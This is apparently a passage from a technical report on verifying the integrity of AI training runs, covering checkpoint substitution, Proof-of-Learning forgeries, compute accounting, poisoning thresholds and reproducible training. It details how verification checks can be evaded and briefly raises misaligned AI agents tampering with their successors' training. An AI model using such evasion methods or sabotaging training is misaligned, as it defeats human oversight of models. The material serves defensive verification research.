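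A stolen key casts doubt on a training run's existing records, because a signature made with it is mathematically identical to a genuine one. A verifier can't separate real records from forged ones by checking them again. A log entry from 2024 proves only that a record existed in 2024. The key may already have been stolen by then, since the weakness was in the hardware before anyone published it. Signing the old records again with a new key would only show that someone vouches for them now.

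How much a verifier should discount a record depends on who had physical access to the machine. The record is still good evidence if an independent company with no reason to help the developer ran the servers in a guarded building. If the developer owned the servers, the verifier should treat the record as the developer's own claim. The same applies to systems like Atlas, whose signing keys come from TEEs. The digests in the records still identify the same checkpoints, and the log still establishes the latest date each record could have been written, because neither depends on the attestation key.

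Encrypted checkpoints are at risk because a key service will release the checkpoint key to anyone with an acceptable quote. The developer should check the service's log for machines it doesn't recognize and for any chip that appears in two places at once. The developer can also limit future key releases to known chips at sites it trusts, but this doesn't help if someone has already stolen a listed chip's key.

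Segment records should keep the complete attestation evidence, including the identity of the key that signed it. If a platform stores only the word "passed", nobody can later find out which segments relied on a compromised chip. On AMD hardware, a compromised key that is unique to one chip casts doubt only on that chip's records, but a compromised issued key that a cloud provider uses on many machines could cast doubt on the records from all of them.

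## Undeclared training and substituted checkpoints between segments

A verifier who can't rely on a platform's signatures can still examine the checkpoints for signs of two kinds of deception. Undeclared training is further training that no record mentions. In the example run, someone could take the step 5,000 checkpoint after segment B, train it for 300 steps on their own data and pass the result to segment C. Substitution replaces a checkpoint with one from another run, such as another project's checkpoint for step 5,000.

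Undeclared training can be short and leaves most of what the model has learned in place. Substituting a checkpoint discards all the declared training up to that point and can bring in the results of a whole run that the developer never reported.

### Who can attempt them

A run-level statement doesn't require anyone to compare the checkpoint file one segment saved with the file the next segment loads, so all four attackers can attempt both deceptions in any gap between segments. An outsider only needs to overwrite the file before the restart.

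A chain of segment records leaves fewer openings if the verifier applies the policy described earlier:

| Attacker | Undeclared training | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can write to storage | Fails, because the new file has the wrong digest | Fails for the same reason |
| Insider who can launch jobs | Possible if they can put their own files in an approved job's output folder | Possible in the same way |
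| Infrastructure operator | Possible during a segment, by changing memory | Possible before the first hash or after the last check |
| Developer who holds the signing keys | Possible | Possible |

With an independent signer, the developer would have to do the hidden training on other machines.

### No stable digest during training

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call substitution a "model swap" attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and then replaces the legitimate one with it. They consider signed checkpoints, with provenance checks at every stage of development, the most promising defence.

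They worry less about direct edits to the weights, which they expect to leave clear traces. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the loss jump above the logged value. Crude edits do leave these signs, but a checkpoint fine-tuned for a few hundred steps need not show either. Kim's rescaled checkpoint also passed the loss test at its restart.

As Banerjee and Aarne point out, checking digests is much harder during training than for a finished model, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable digest to compare them with. Between two segments, however, the state should not change, so the digest from the last save can serve as the reference. Undeclared training inside a segment is harder to detect because nobody knows in advance what the digest at step 5,400 should be.

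Saving a snapshot at every step would give an auditor more to examine, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a bottleneck. If each checkpoint were as large as Beam's, saving one for each of the example run's 10,000 lineage steps would take 77,000 TB. Banerjee and Aarne suggest more research on deterministic training that auditors can repeat.

Their report rates nation states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. It singles out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. A developer should therefore not let one person both approve a checkpoint and control the signing key. The report also warns that misaligned AI agents may one day tamper with their successors' training. An agent with permission to launch jobs would have the same opportunities as the insider in the table.

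### Looking for evidence in the checkpoints

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops many of the tests that later work uses or tries to beat. In its scheme, the developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the saved weights. The verifier looks for signs that the transcript is false.

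Their main experiments trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. Training ran for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 intervals.

The first test measures the distance the weights move between neighbouring checkpoints, treating all the weights as one long list of coordinates. In honest training, these distances are normally similar from one interval to the next, so an unusually large one is suspicious. The test comes from earlier work on Proof-of-Learning, which checks who trained a model by re-executing the training.

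The second test uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple score:

```
memorization  =  average loss on held-out text  −  loss on the passage
```

Suppose the average loss on held-out text stays at 3.20, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.19 to 3.12 when the model trains on it. The passage's memorization score rises from 0.01 to 0.08. On average, the score should be highest in the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, then fade. The effect is noisy for a single passage but clear when the verifier averages over a sample of the data from each interval.

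A dishonest developer could also look for a second, harmless dataset that would explain the same checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate a random seed from the digests of all the training examples and a number the developer chooses. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one example, the order changes completely and no longer matches the memorization pattern in the real checkpoints.

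This rule must be adjusted for the example run, because the team decided to skip 100 batches only after it saw the loss spike. The seed should come from the dataset declared at step 0, and the skip should be recorded as a signed amendment. Recalculating the seed without those batches would change the order of all the data the model had already seen.

### Four false histories

Choi and colleagues tried four ways of falsifying a transcript.

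In a glued run, the developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another and presents them as one. The undisclosed first part of the second run could contain any data. The experiment switched to a different GPT-2 run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights moved much further than usual at the join, and the new checkpoint showed no memorization of the data from earlier intervals. The example run would be a glued run if segment C started from another project's checkpoint.

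An attacker can hide the large jump by inventing checkpoints between the two runs, each a weighted average of the old and new weights (for example, 80% old and 20% new). Choi and colleagues chose the averages so that the loss on held-out text looked normal. The memorization test still detected the invented checkpoints, because their weights had not come from training on the claimed data. The attacker could briefly train each one on that data, but this would change the weights more, which the weight-change test might detect.

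Added data is harder to find. The experiments increased the data in one interval by 50% with more web text, or by 5% with code from GitHub. The memorization test didn't detect either addition, because a verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about. But the weights moved further than usual in the affected interval, and rerunning it confirmed the difference. If the developer adds data to every interval, the weights move further in all of them and none stands out, so the verifier has to rerun some intervals chosen at random.

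A developer can also omit data while claiming to have used it. To detect this, the verifier measures how much each passage's memorization score rises over the interval, for both the claimed data and held-out text. Skipped passages should score like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the cutoff for the lowest tenth of the held-out group. If only 2% of the claimed passages fall below that cutoff, the developer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the claimed passages. This estimate separated complete intervals from ones in which the developer had omitted as little as 5% of the data.

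The omission test also helps detect a developer who replaces declared data with the same amount of secret data. This swap can keep the weight changes at their normal size, but the model will not show the expected memorization of the passages that were replaced.

### What the tests cost and miss

For each interval, the memorization tests require the verifier to calculate the loss on four samples, each 1% of the interval's size. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so the tests take 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the original training computation. For the example run's lineage steps, that is about 24 GPU-hours, not counting any intervals that the verifier reruns.

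Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a modest amount of data added to a few intervals, so it can't yet find inserted backdoors or copyright violations. They say it also can't detect small edits to the weights, and that a developer might hide a larger change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than the one reported in the transcript. They also warn that combining attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

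The first limit is serious because a backdoor can take far less data than the tests added. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents, averaging 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Those documents total about 287,500 tokens, or roughly 0.06% of one interval in the GPT-2 run. The smallest addition in the main GPT-2 tests was 5%, more than 80 times as much.

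The method does not apply to reinforcement learning either, because nobody can calculate the seed from data that does not yet exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limitation and calls for more robust ways to verify training data, including proof that a developer did not use a particular dataset. The gap matters for a run like Beam's, which included about four weeks of reinforcement learning. If the developer trains on large batches of data and knows the contents of each batch before training on it, a new seed for each batch can still fix the order.

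Interrupted runs also create false alarms. A changed learning rate or a smaller batch after a machine failure can alter the distance between checkpoints without deception. The verifier should compare each distance with the recorded settings, and should use the checkpoint graph rather than step numbers to choose which checkpoints to compare. Otherwise, it might compare checkpoint 6,000 from segment B with checkpoint 7,000 from segment C and mistake the fork for two unrelated runs glued together.

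### Tests on larger models

Choi and colleagues repeated some experiments on Pythia, a family of models whose creators published intermediate checkpoints and the exact data order. Across models from 70 million to one billion parameters, memorization was clearer in the larger ones. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, the effect was hard to see in the smallest model but still clear in the largest. Interpolated checkpoints were also detectable in the billion-parameter model. No published test of glued or interpolated runs on a larger model has turned up.

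Later work confirms the underlying effect on models with up to 12 billion parameters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to help a developer prove that someone else's model derives from its own. The test compares each passage's position in the developer's training order with the probability the suspect model assigns to it. A derived model tends to assign higher probability to passages from late in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independently trained model should show no such relationship.

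The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing such a strong relationship by chance was at most about one in 100 million. It also distinguished two 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models that had trained on similar data in different orders.

A verifier could use this test to look for a substituted checkpoint. A genuine checkpoint from step 5,000 of the example run should reflect the order of batches 1 to 5,000, while a checkpoint from another project should not. The test would work even if the developer had deleted all earlier checkpoints.

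But the original test assumes that the developer reports its data order truthfully. A dishonest developer could measure the probability that the foreign checkpoint assigns to each passage, sort the passages by that probability and declare the result as the training order, which would then pass the test. The developer therefore has to commit to the order before training, either through the seed rule or by logging it.

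Two 2026 papers compared Choi and colleagues' method with newer ones. Liu and Sharma found that Choi's method did not reliably detect added data. Their own system signs a record of every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. It detected additions, omissions and replacements with near certainty at the amounts that poisoning attacks normally need.

Those results depend on how widely an attacker spreads the changes. If each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the probability of missing all k altered updates is 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.7% for 500 updates but 90% for ten. Liu and Sharma distributed their test attacks evenly. The 250 poisoned documents in the earlier calculation would fit into a single batch of the GPT-2 run, where random checks at this rate would miss them 99% of the time. However, poisoning a single batch may work less well than spreading the documents evenly.

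Liu and Sharma also tested small weight edits on a model with 100 million parameters. They tried to change its answers to selected text while keeping its other answers and its weight fingerprint the same. The fingerprint exposed every edited model they report. Their larger runs, with up to two billion parameters, mainly measured speed and memory use.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning that a company pays a provider to do. The simulated attacker knows the verification rule and changes the gradients as much as it can without failing the check. The attack altered selected predictions but left overall benchmark results almost unchanged. Each of the three existing methods tested, including the one from Choi and colleagues, failed in at least one setting. The new method, which compares gradients during re-execution, withstood the attack in every setting. However, Su and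 colleagues exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer values, so they did not test a false Adam average in a checkpoint.

### Recognizing harmful fine-tuning

These tests check whether the declared training produced a checkpoint. Another approach tries to determine what an unknown change to the weights was meant to achieve. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs only the weights before and after fine-tuning. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

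TRACE works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune copies of a trusted model for known purposes: complying with harmful requests, refusing them, or doing ordinary tasks.
2. Subtract the original weights from each copy, and average the differences for each purpose.
3. Subtract the original weights from the unknown checkpoint, and find the mixture of harmful and non-harmful averages that comes closest to this difference.
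4. Calculate the harmful average's share of the mixture.

If the best mixture uses 0.3 of the harmful average and 0.9 of the non-harmful one, the score is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. A higher score indicates a larger proportion of harmful training examples, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful.

Bao and colleagues tested 760 checkpoints from four models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on data containing between 0% and 100% harmful examples. TRACE's scores ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly by their share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992 (1 is perfect). The ranking also held for models with up to 32 billion parameters. In another test, two copies of a model were trained on the same harmful requests, one to comply and the other to refuse. Their scores differed clearly, so TRACE was not just detecting exposure to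 harmful text.

When only 5% of the examples were harmful, a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scored higher than a harmless one 99.5% of the time. Backdoors were much harder to detect. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger word, the figure was 23.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding examples of similar backdoors to the reference set raised it to 72.1%. A low score therefore should not reassure a verifier who does not know which kind of backdoor to look for.

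TRACE could help investigate a digest mismatch at the start of a segment. A verifier with both the genuine and altered checkpoints can use it to estimate whether someone trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The verifier could also use TRACE to check a recorded fine-tuning segment that the developer describes as safety training. TRACE is less suited to the middle of pretraining, where 1,000 ordinary steps change the weights in many ways that the reference copies do not represent. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning to future work.

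TRACE also needs a trusted starting point. If the developer substituted the base model before the comparison, the score reflects only the later change and may miss whatever the substituted model already contained.

### Accounting for GPU-hours

One goal Choi and colleagues set for a verifier is to detect developers who underreport training to avoid oversight. Their tests examine the weights for signs of this. A verifier can also use compute accounting, which compares the computing time used on the cluster with the recorded training steps.

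The example run executed 11,200 steps at 640 GPU-seconds each, or about 1,991 GPU-hours. Suppose an independent meter shows that the cluster used 2,200 GPU-hours. The amount left to explain depends on whether the records include discarded steps:

| | Discarded steps recorded | Discarded steps not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the records | 11,200 | 10,000 |
| GPU-hours they explain | 1,991 | 1,778 |
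| GPU-hours left | 209 | 422 |
| Further steps possible in that time | 1,175 | 2,375 |

The remaining 209 GPU-hours would be enough for about 1,175 undeclared steps, which 64 GPUs could finish in 3.3 hours. Without records of the discarded steps, the verifier would have about 422 GPU-hours to explain and could not tell how much of that was genuinely wasted. The developer could then blame the crash and the abandoned branch for compute used in hidden training.

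Some of the 209 GPU-hours may be ordinary overhead. If each of the three segments took ten minutes to start, startup would account for 27 GPU-hours. Saving checkpoints, running evaluations and waiting for engineers to make decisions also take time. The run's overall efficiency would not look suspicious, because lineage steps would make up 81% of the metered time, which is higher than Beam's goodput of 77.0%. Comparing efficiency with other runs is therefore too crude to detect undeclared training, and the platform should log how long each kind of overhead lasted.

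A dishonest developer could also invent discarded steps. Suppose that after segment A crashes at step 3,200, the developer uses the same 64 GPUs for secret training equivalent to 700 steps, then records the crash at step 3,900. The meter shows 693 GPU-hours for segment A, exactly what 3,900 steps would need. No checkpoint contradicts the claim, because the next save was not due until step 4,000.

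The time between saves limits how much lost training a developer can invent when a run crashes. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it can claim almost 1,000 discarded steps per crash, and saving every 100 steps reduces that to fewer than 100. Logging a state digest every few minutes would lower the limit further, and a verifier could rerun a short stretch to check that the digests came from the declared training.

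The developer can also exaggerate how long a step takes. If a step takes 10 seconds on 64 GPUs and 20 seconds on 32, but the developer claims 10.5 and 21 seconds, the same 11,200 steps appear to need 100 more GPU-hours, which is enough to hide 560 undeclared steps. The verifier should time the steps itself on the same kind of hardware.

If the developer never ran segments A and B and started C from another project's checkpoint, the metered compute would be about 1,102 GPU-hours less than declared. But if A and B ran and someone then replaced the resulting checkpoint, the totals would match and metering would not reveal the substitution.

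Compute accounting is best at finding large amounts of undeclared training on metered machines. It can't detect training on another cluster, and a short fine-tuning job is too small to stand out. Bao and colleagues used only 100 examples and 100 optimization steps for each of their 760 test checkpoints, and that little compute would fall within the margin of error of a large run's accounts.

The verifier should account for GPU-hours in each segment as well as in the whole run. The recorded steps account for 569 GPU-hours in segment A, 533 in B and 889 in C. If the meter shows almost all of the extra 209 GPU-hours during segment C, the verifier should concentrate its re-execution there.

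## Checking a segment by running it again

Compute accounts can help a verifier find a suspicious segment, but they don't show what that segment computed. To check this, the verifier re-executes the segment by loading its starting checkpoint, training with the recorded data, code and settings, and comparing the result with the segment's saved checkpoint. For example, to test the first 1,000 steps of segment C, the verifier starts from checkpoint 5,000* and compares its own state at step 6,000 with checkpoint 6,000 (C). This takes 5.6 hours on 32 GPUs.

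Repeating a segment honestly often gives a different result, so the verifier must either accept small differences or make the training repeatable. If training were perfectly repeatable, the verifier could check the segment by comparing two digests.

### Why honest repetitions differ

The order of additions affects rounding, and in some fast GPU programs that order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Running the same job twice on the same machine can therefore give different results. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) explains that these rounding differences compound during training because each step builds on the previous one.

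Changing the hardware adds further differences. The manufacturer's matrix-multiplication library uses different kernels (small GPU programs) on different chips, and these add numbers in different orders. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that A100, L40S and H100 GPUs gave different results for this reason. *OPEN-1B* (2026) lists two more causes: some programs round once after multiplying and adding while others round after each operation, and some hardware replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Approximations of functions such as exponentials can also vary between platforms, according to the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025).

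The number of workers matters too, because gradients from 64 GPUs form different partial sums than gradients from 32, and splitting a matrix among more GPUs changes the order of additions inside a layer. The verifier should therefore use the segment's own GPU type and parallelism layout if possible, and follow the membership records if machines joined or left. The layout of earlier segments doesn't matter. For example, rerunning segment C starts from 5,000*, so it needs C's 32-GPU layout but not B's 64-GPU one.

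### Measuring the difference

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to measure how far a repetition lands from the claimed result. They compare two distances between complete sets of weights:

```
reproduction error  =  distance(claimed weights, repeated weights)
reference distance  =  distance(two independently trained models)
normalized error    =  largest reproduction error / reference distance
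```

A normalized error near 0 means the repeated weights almost match the claimed ones, while an error near 1 means they are about as far from the claimed ones as an unrelated model's weights would be.

The main test used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 78,000 steps on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The repetitions used the same initial weights and the same batches.

| What they repeated | Normalized error |
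|---|---|
| Each step separately, from the recorded weights | 0.001 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 0.569 |
| The whole run, with ordinary operations | 0.955 |

An honest repetition of the whole run produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Deterministic operations slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and didn't reduce the reproduction error for the larger ResNet-50. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint after every pass through the data (390 steps) worked better than using deterministic operations for the whole run, because the reproduction error starts from zero at each checkpoint.

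The verifier then sets a tolerance above the honest noise and well below 1. Later experiments used 0.008. Independently trained ResNet-20 models were about 71.5 units apart, so this tolerance accepts any checkpoint within 0.57 units of the repeated one, which is about 1% of the weights' overall distance from zero. The rounding attack on released weights described earlier needed changes of at most about 0.6% per weight, so a 1% tolerance leaves room for deliberate changes as well as noise.

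Small changes can also add up, because each repetition starts from the claimed checkpoint and not from the verifier's previous result. If a developer moves the weights by almost 0.008 in the same direction before each of ten saves, and later training doesn't undo the shifts, the developer can move them by up to 0.08 in total and still pass every test.

### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

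Jia and colleagues designed a scheme to help developers prove that they had trained a model if someone else stole it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the batches, settings and digests of the training data. To save computation, the verifier reruns only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since a forged history is likely to contain large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a history would take at least as much work as training the model. They analyzed particular attacks to support this, but didn't prove it for every possible attack.

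Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a cheaper forgery. It starts with the stolen model and works as follows:

1. Choose initial weights that look random but lie as close as possible to the stolen model.
2. Invent intermediate checkpoints so close together that each one is within the tolerance of the next.
3. Alter the training images invisibly until they produce almost no gradient.
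4. Submit the invented checkpoints and altered images as the training history.

When the verifier reruns an interval, the weights barely change. The next claimed checkpoint is also within the tolerance, so the test passes even though no training connects the two checkpoints.

Each forged step needs about 31 gradient calculations, compared with one for an honest step. But the forger can invent a much shorter history, and a forgery with fewer than about 2,516 steps takes less computation than the 78,000 honest steps. In experiments on CIFAR-10, forgeries with between 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed the check and took less time than training. A faster version of the attack raised the upper limit to 6,000 steps. The attacks also worked on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes from ImageNet.

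Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom also worked on the original scheme, defended it in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had chosen how often to save checkpoints, which is the verifier's choice to make. For CIFAR-100, the attack used 100-step intervals and a tolerance of 0.1. When Fang and colleagues made both about ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked.

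They then presented two stronger attacks of their own. In the "infinitesimal update" attack, the forger places the checkpoints along a straight line from random initial weights to the stolen model and claims a learning rate close to zero. The data can be random. Creating each checkpoint takes less computation than running the model once, and the forgery passed even when the verifier repeated every interval.

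The other attack exploits the verifier's rule of checking the largest changes. If the verifier checks five per pass, the forger performs five genuine updates with a high learning rate and invents the rest, so the verifier selects only the genuine ones.

Fang and colleagues also tested a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update. The difference between the claimed and repeated updates must be smaller than the shorter of the two updates. Suppose a forger covers 71.5 units in 200 equal pieces, so that each claimed update is about 0.36 units long, while the verifier's repetition moves only 0.00001. The difference of nearly 0.36 passes a fixed tolerance of 0.57 but fails the new rule, which requires a difference below 0.00001. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future ones. They concluded that a provably secure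 version would require a better understanding of how noise affects training.

These forgeries are less of a threat to a run with a declared plan, because they need altered data or a false learning rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who already knows the dataset can easily detect the altered images. A learning rate near zero would contradict the signed schedule. A developer could still cheat by making small, targeted changes within the tolerance while otherwise following the plan, as in the attack on outsourced fine-tuning that Su and colleagues tested.

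### Making cheating unprofitable

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to make cheating unprofitable for someone paid to train models, a more modest goal than catching every forgery. Its protocol dictates the random seed and requires an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. The trainer publishes a digest after each stage, and the verifier waits until the digests are published before choosing random stages to repeat.

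Assuming honest verifiers and no competition between trainers, their formula requires the verifier to check only 16 stages of a 1,000-stage run when the reward is twice the computing cost. A trainer who skips much of the work will probably lose the reward, and skipping very little saves almost nothing.

This logic does not protect against a developer with other motives. If only one stage is false, checking 16 of 1,000 finds it 1.6% of the time. That is acceptable if the developer wanted to save 0.1% of the computation, but not if the false stage contains a backdoor.

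Verifiers also need a reason to do their work, because if nobody cheats, they can earn the same fee by approving everything. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the trainer secretly use one of two alternative seeds in some stages, and reward verifiers who identify them. In their experiments, the trainer used an alternative seed in 20% of the stages, and five verifiers checked each task.

The experiments trained small models on CIFAR and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one RTX 4090 GPU. Forgeries that affected every stage always failed, while the success of those that affected only some stages depended on how many stages the verifiers checked. Using a single GPU avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is that different machines may round differently. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote and suggest high precision with a very low tolerance. Verifiers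 would then again have to accept small mismatches, although a smaller tolerance leaves less room for an attack.

### Getting the same bits on different machines

One way to remove the tolerance is to record how the original machine rounded. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) calculates each operation in higher precision than necessary and then rounds the result. Rounding usually removes small differences between GPUs, unless a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if two GPUs calculate 0.12499 and 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

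The auditor should copy a logged choice only if the auditor's own value is also near the boundary. Otherwise the trainer could use the log to alter results at will. *Verde* (2025) criticizes the method for assuming that hardware differences always stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee. The extra precision is also a burden for large models, which are usually trained in 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time.

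*Verde* instead uses RepOps, a library from the company Gensyn that performs operations in the same order on all hardware. According to *OPEN-1B*, whose title describes a "fully auditable training run", the library also uses one convention for multiplying and adding, replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero everywhere, and derives each random number from its position in a fixed sequence. In each case, every machine has to behave like the least capable one. This sacrifices some speed, because a fixed order is rarely the fastest for every chip.

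In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) imitate the trainer's GPU on an ordinary processor, without changing how the GPU itself runs. They designed tests to find out how NVIDIA's matrix hardware rounds, handles tiny numbers and orders its additions. Their program reproduced matrix multiplications exactly in every test, across three generations of GPU and three number formats with 8 or 16 bits. The method would suit a dispute about a single multiplication, but a full training step also includes other operations and communication between GPUs, and ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat a large segment.

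### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Exact results make it possible to settle a dispute without repeating the whole segment. *Verde* applies an older idea, refereed delegation, to training. Two parties perform the same computation, and if they disagree, a referee with little computing power decides who is right.

Suppose the developer and an auditor both run segment C from 5,000* and get different results at step 10,000. The referee asks each for a digest of its state at step 7,500. If the digests match, the disagreement began later; otherwise, it began earlier. Repeatedly halving the range narrows the 5,000 steps, in at most 13 rounds, to a single step that both parties started from the same state and finished in different ones. The same kind of search within that step finds the first operation on which they disagree, and the referee repeats only that operation.

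Refereed delegation works only if at least one party is honest and both use exact arithmetic. With ordinary GPU arithmetic, two honest parties could disagree after the first step, so a disagreement would not show the referee that either was dishonest. The auditor still has to run the full segment before the dispute begins, so refereed delegation saves computing time for the referee but not for the auditor.

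### Deterministic training of large models

According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly train large language models deterministically as standard practice, so that repeated runs match bit for bit. In a widely used program for attention (the part of a language model that relates words to one another), the deterministic mode lowers throughput by up to 37.9%, because parts of the chip must wait to add their results in a fixed order. *DASH* rearranges the work to reduce the waiting, which makes the deterministic backward pass, where gradients are calculated, up to 1.28 times as fast. Even if both maximum figures applied to the same case, throughput would still be about 20% below normal.

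Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable text generation, since the model trains on its own answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical output, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. A later implementation reduced the drop to about 34%, and its developers extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

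Reproducing a job's results on the same setup is easier than matching them after a change in the hardware or in how the work is split across GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels whose output stays the same when the number of GPUs sharing each matrix changes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Both papers mainly concern text generation, which doesn't include most of the computation in a training step.

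*CertiSum* (2026) goes furthest, claiming bitwise-identical training across both platforms and parallelism layouts in MXFP4, a four-bit number format. If this holds for large runs, an auditor could repeat segment C on 64 GPUs of another type and still compare digests. No independent confirmation has turned up. Until it does, a developer who wants repeatable segments should record the exact hardware and software and make sure an auditor can still obtain both.

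### Proofs that need no re-execution

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it or seeing its private inputs. The developer does extra work to create the proof, and the verifier can check it very quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that certify only some property of the training or its result.

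Proving every step is slow. Kaizen, one of the systems compared in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), takes 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving the example run's 10,000 lineage steps would take 102 days, and large language models are far bigger than VGG-11.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove if most of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving time per step, so a 1,000-step job would need about 5 to 9 hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The proof requires simplified arithmetic, which made the model's perplexity 2–3% worse. These figures need independent confirmation, because the paper is a preprint with long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing.

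*zkLLMPoT* certifies the outcome of training instead of proving each step. Its prototype reportedly certifies a much larger model in less time than earlier systems take to prove a single step of a small one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof of this kind, which shows that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation needed doesn't grow with the number of training steps, since the proof doesn't cover them. But a substituted checkpoint with an equally good score would also pass, so such a proof can't replace a record of how the developer trained the model.

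### How many segments to repeat

Repeating a whole run costs as much as training it, so a verifier will usually choose a sample. Suppose a run has 20 equally long segments and the verifier repeats three at random. If one segment is false, the sample includes it 3/20, or 15%, of the time. If ten are false, the chance that the sample misses all of them is:

```
10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18  =  0.105
```

The sample therefore includes at least one false segment 89% of the time.

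| False segments out of 20 | Chance that a sample of three includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% |

These are the odds of selecting a false segment, and the odds of detecting it are lower if the test has a tolerance. Random sampling is good at exposing a largely invented history but poor at finding a single short manipulation. To have a 95% chance of selecting one false segment, the verifier would have to rerun 19 of the 20 segments.

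Rerunning even three segments of a large run takes a lot of compute. For Beam's pretraining, repeating 15% of the retained steps would take roughly 370,000 GPU-hours on the same hardware. The verifier should wait until the developer has logged all the records, then choose the sample using random numbers that the developer can't predict. The attack on the largest updates works because the forger knows in advance where the verifier will look.

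### Repeating the steps next to a gap

A verifier who prefers to concentrate on the gaps can't tell whether someone replaced a checkpoint or trained it further there by repeating the segment that follows. If someone trained the step 5,000 checkpoint for 300 undeclared steps before segment C began, C started from the altered checkpoint, so repeating C from the same file will produce matching results.

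The verifier has to repeat the steps before the gap and compare the result with the checkpoint that the next segment loaded. In the example, this means training from step 4,000 to step 5,000, converting the result for 32 GPUs and comparing it with 5,000*. The training takes 2.8 hours on 64 GPUs, and the conversion takes additional time. If the verifier trusts the digests in the records, comparing B's output with the conversion's input takes much less compute. Re-execution is worth the extra compute when the developer controls the signing keys and could have listed the altered checkpoint as B's genuine output.

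If each of the 20 segments contains ten checkpoint intervals, repeating three whole segments means repeating 30 intervals. With the same amount of computation, the verifier could repeat the last interval before each of the 19 gaps and 11 others chosen at random. With exact arithmetic, this would expose undeclared training in any gap, provided the checkpoint at the start of the repeated interval is genuine. However, a developer who expects this can put the false interval elsewhere. The 11 random checks would then find it only 6% of the time, while three whole segments chosen at random would include it 15% of the time. Checking the gaps therefore makes most sense when other controls, such as an independent signer, already cover what happens inside the segments.

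A developer can also falsify the step 4,000 checkpoint so that the repeated interval matches again. The false state must then come from an earlier interval, which can be checked the same way, back to step 0. If every interval reproduces exactly and the initial weights are genuine, no undeclared training can have gone into the final model. Checking only some intervals leaves their starting checkpoints unproven.

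Jia and colleagues use a chain of trust, in which a run that starts from existing weights must include a proof for those weights too. If each segment is checked against a tolerance, a longer chain makes an honest run more likely to be rejected. For example, if each of 20 honest segments passes 99% of the time, all 20 pass only 82% of the time.

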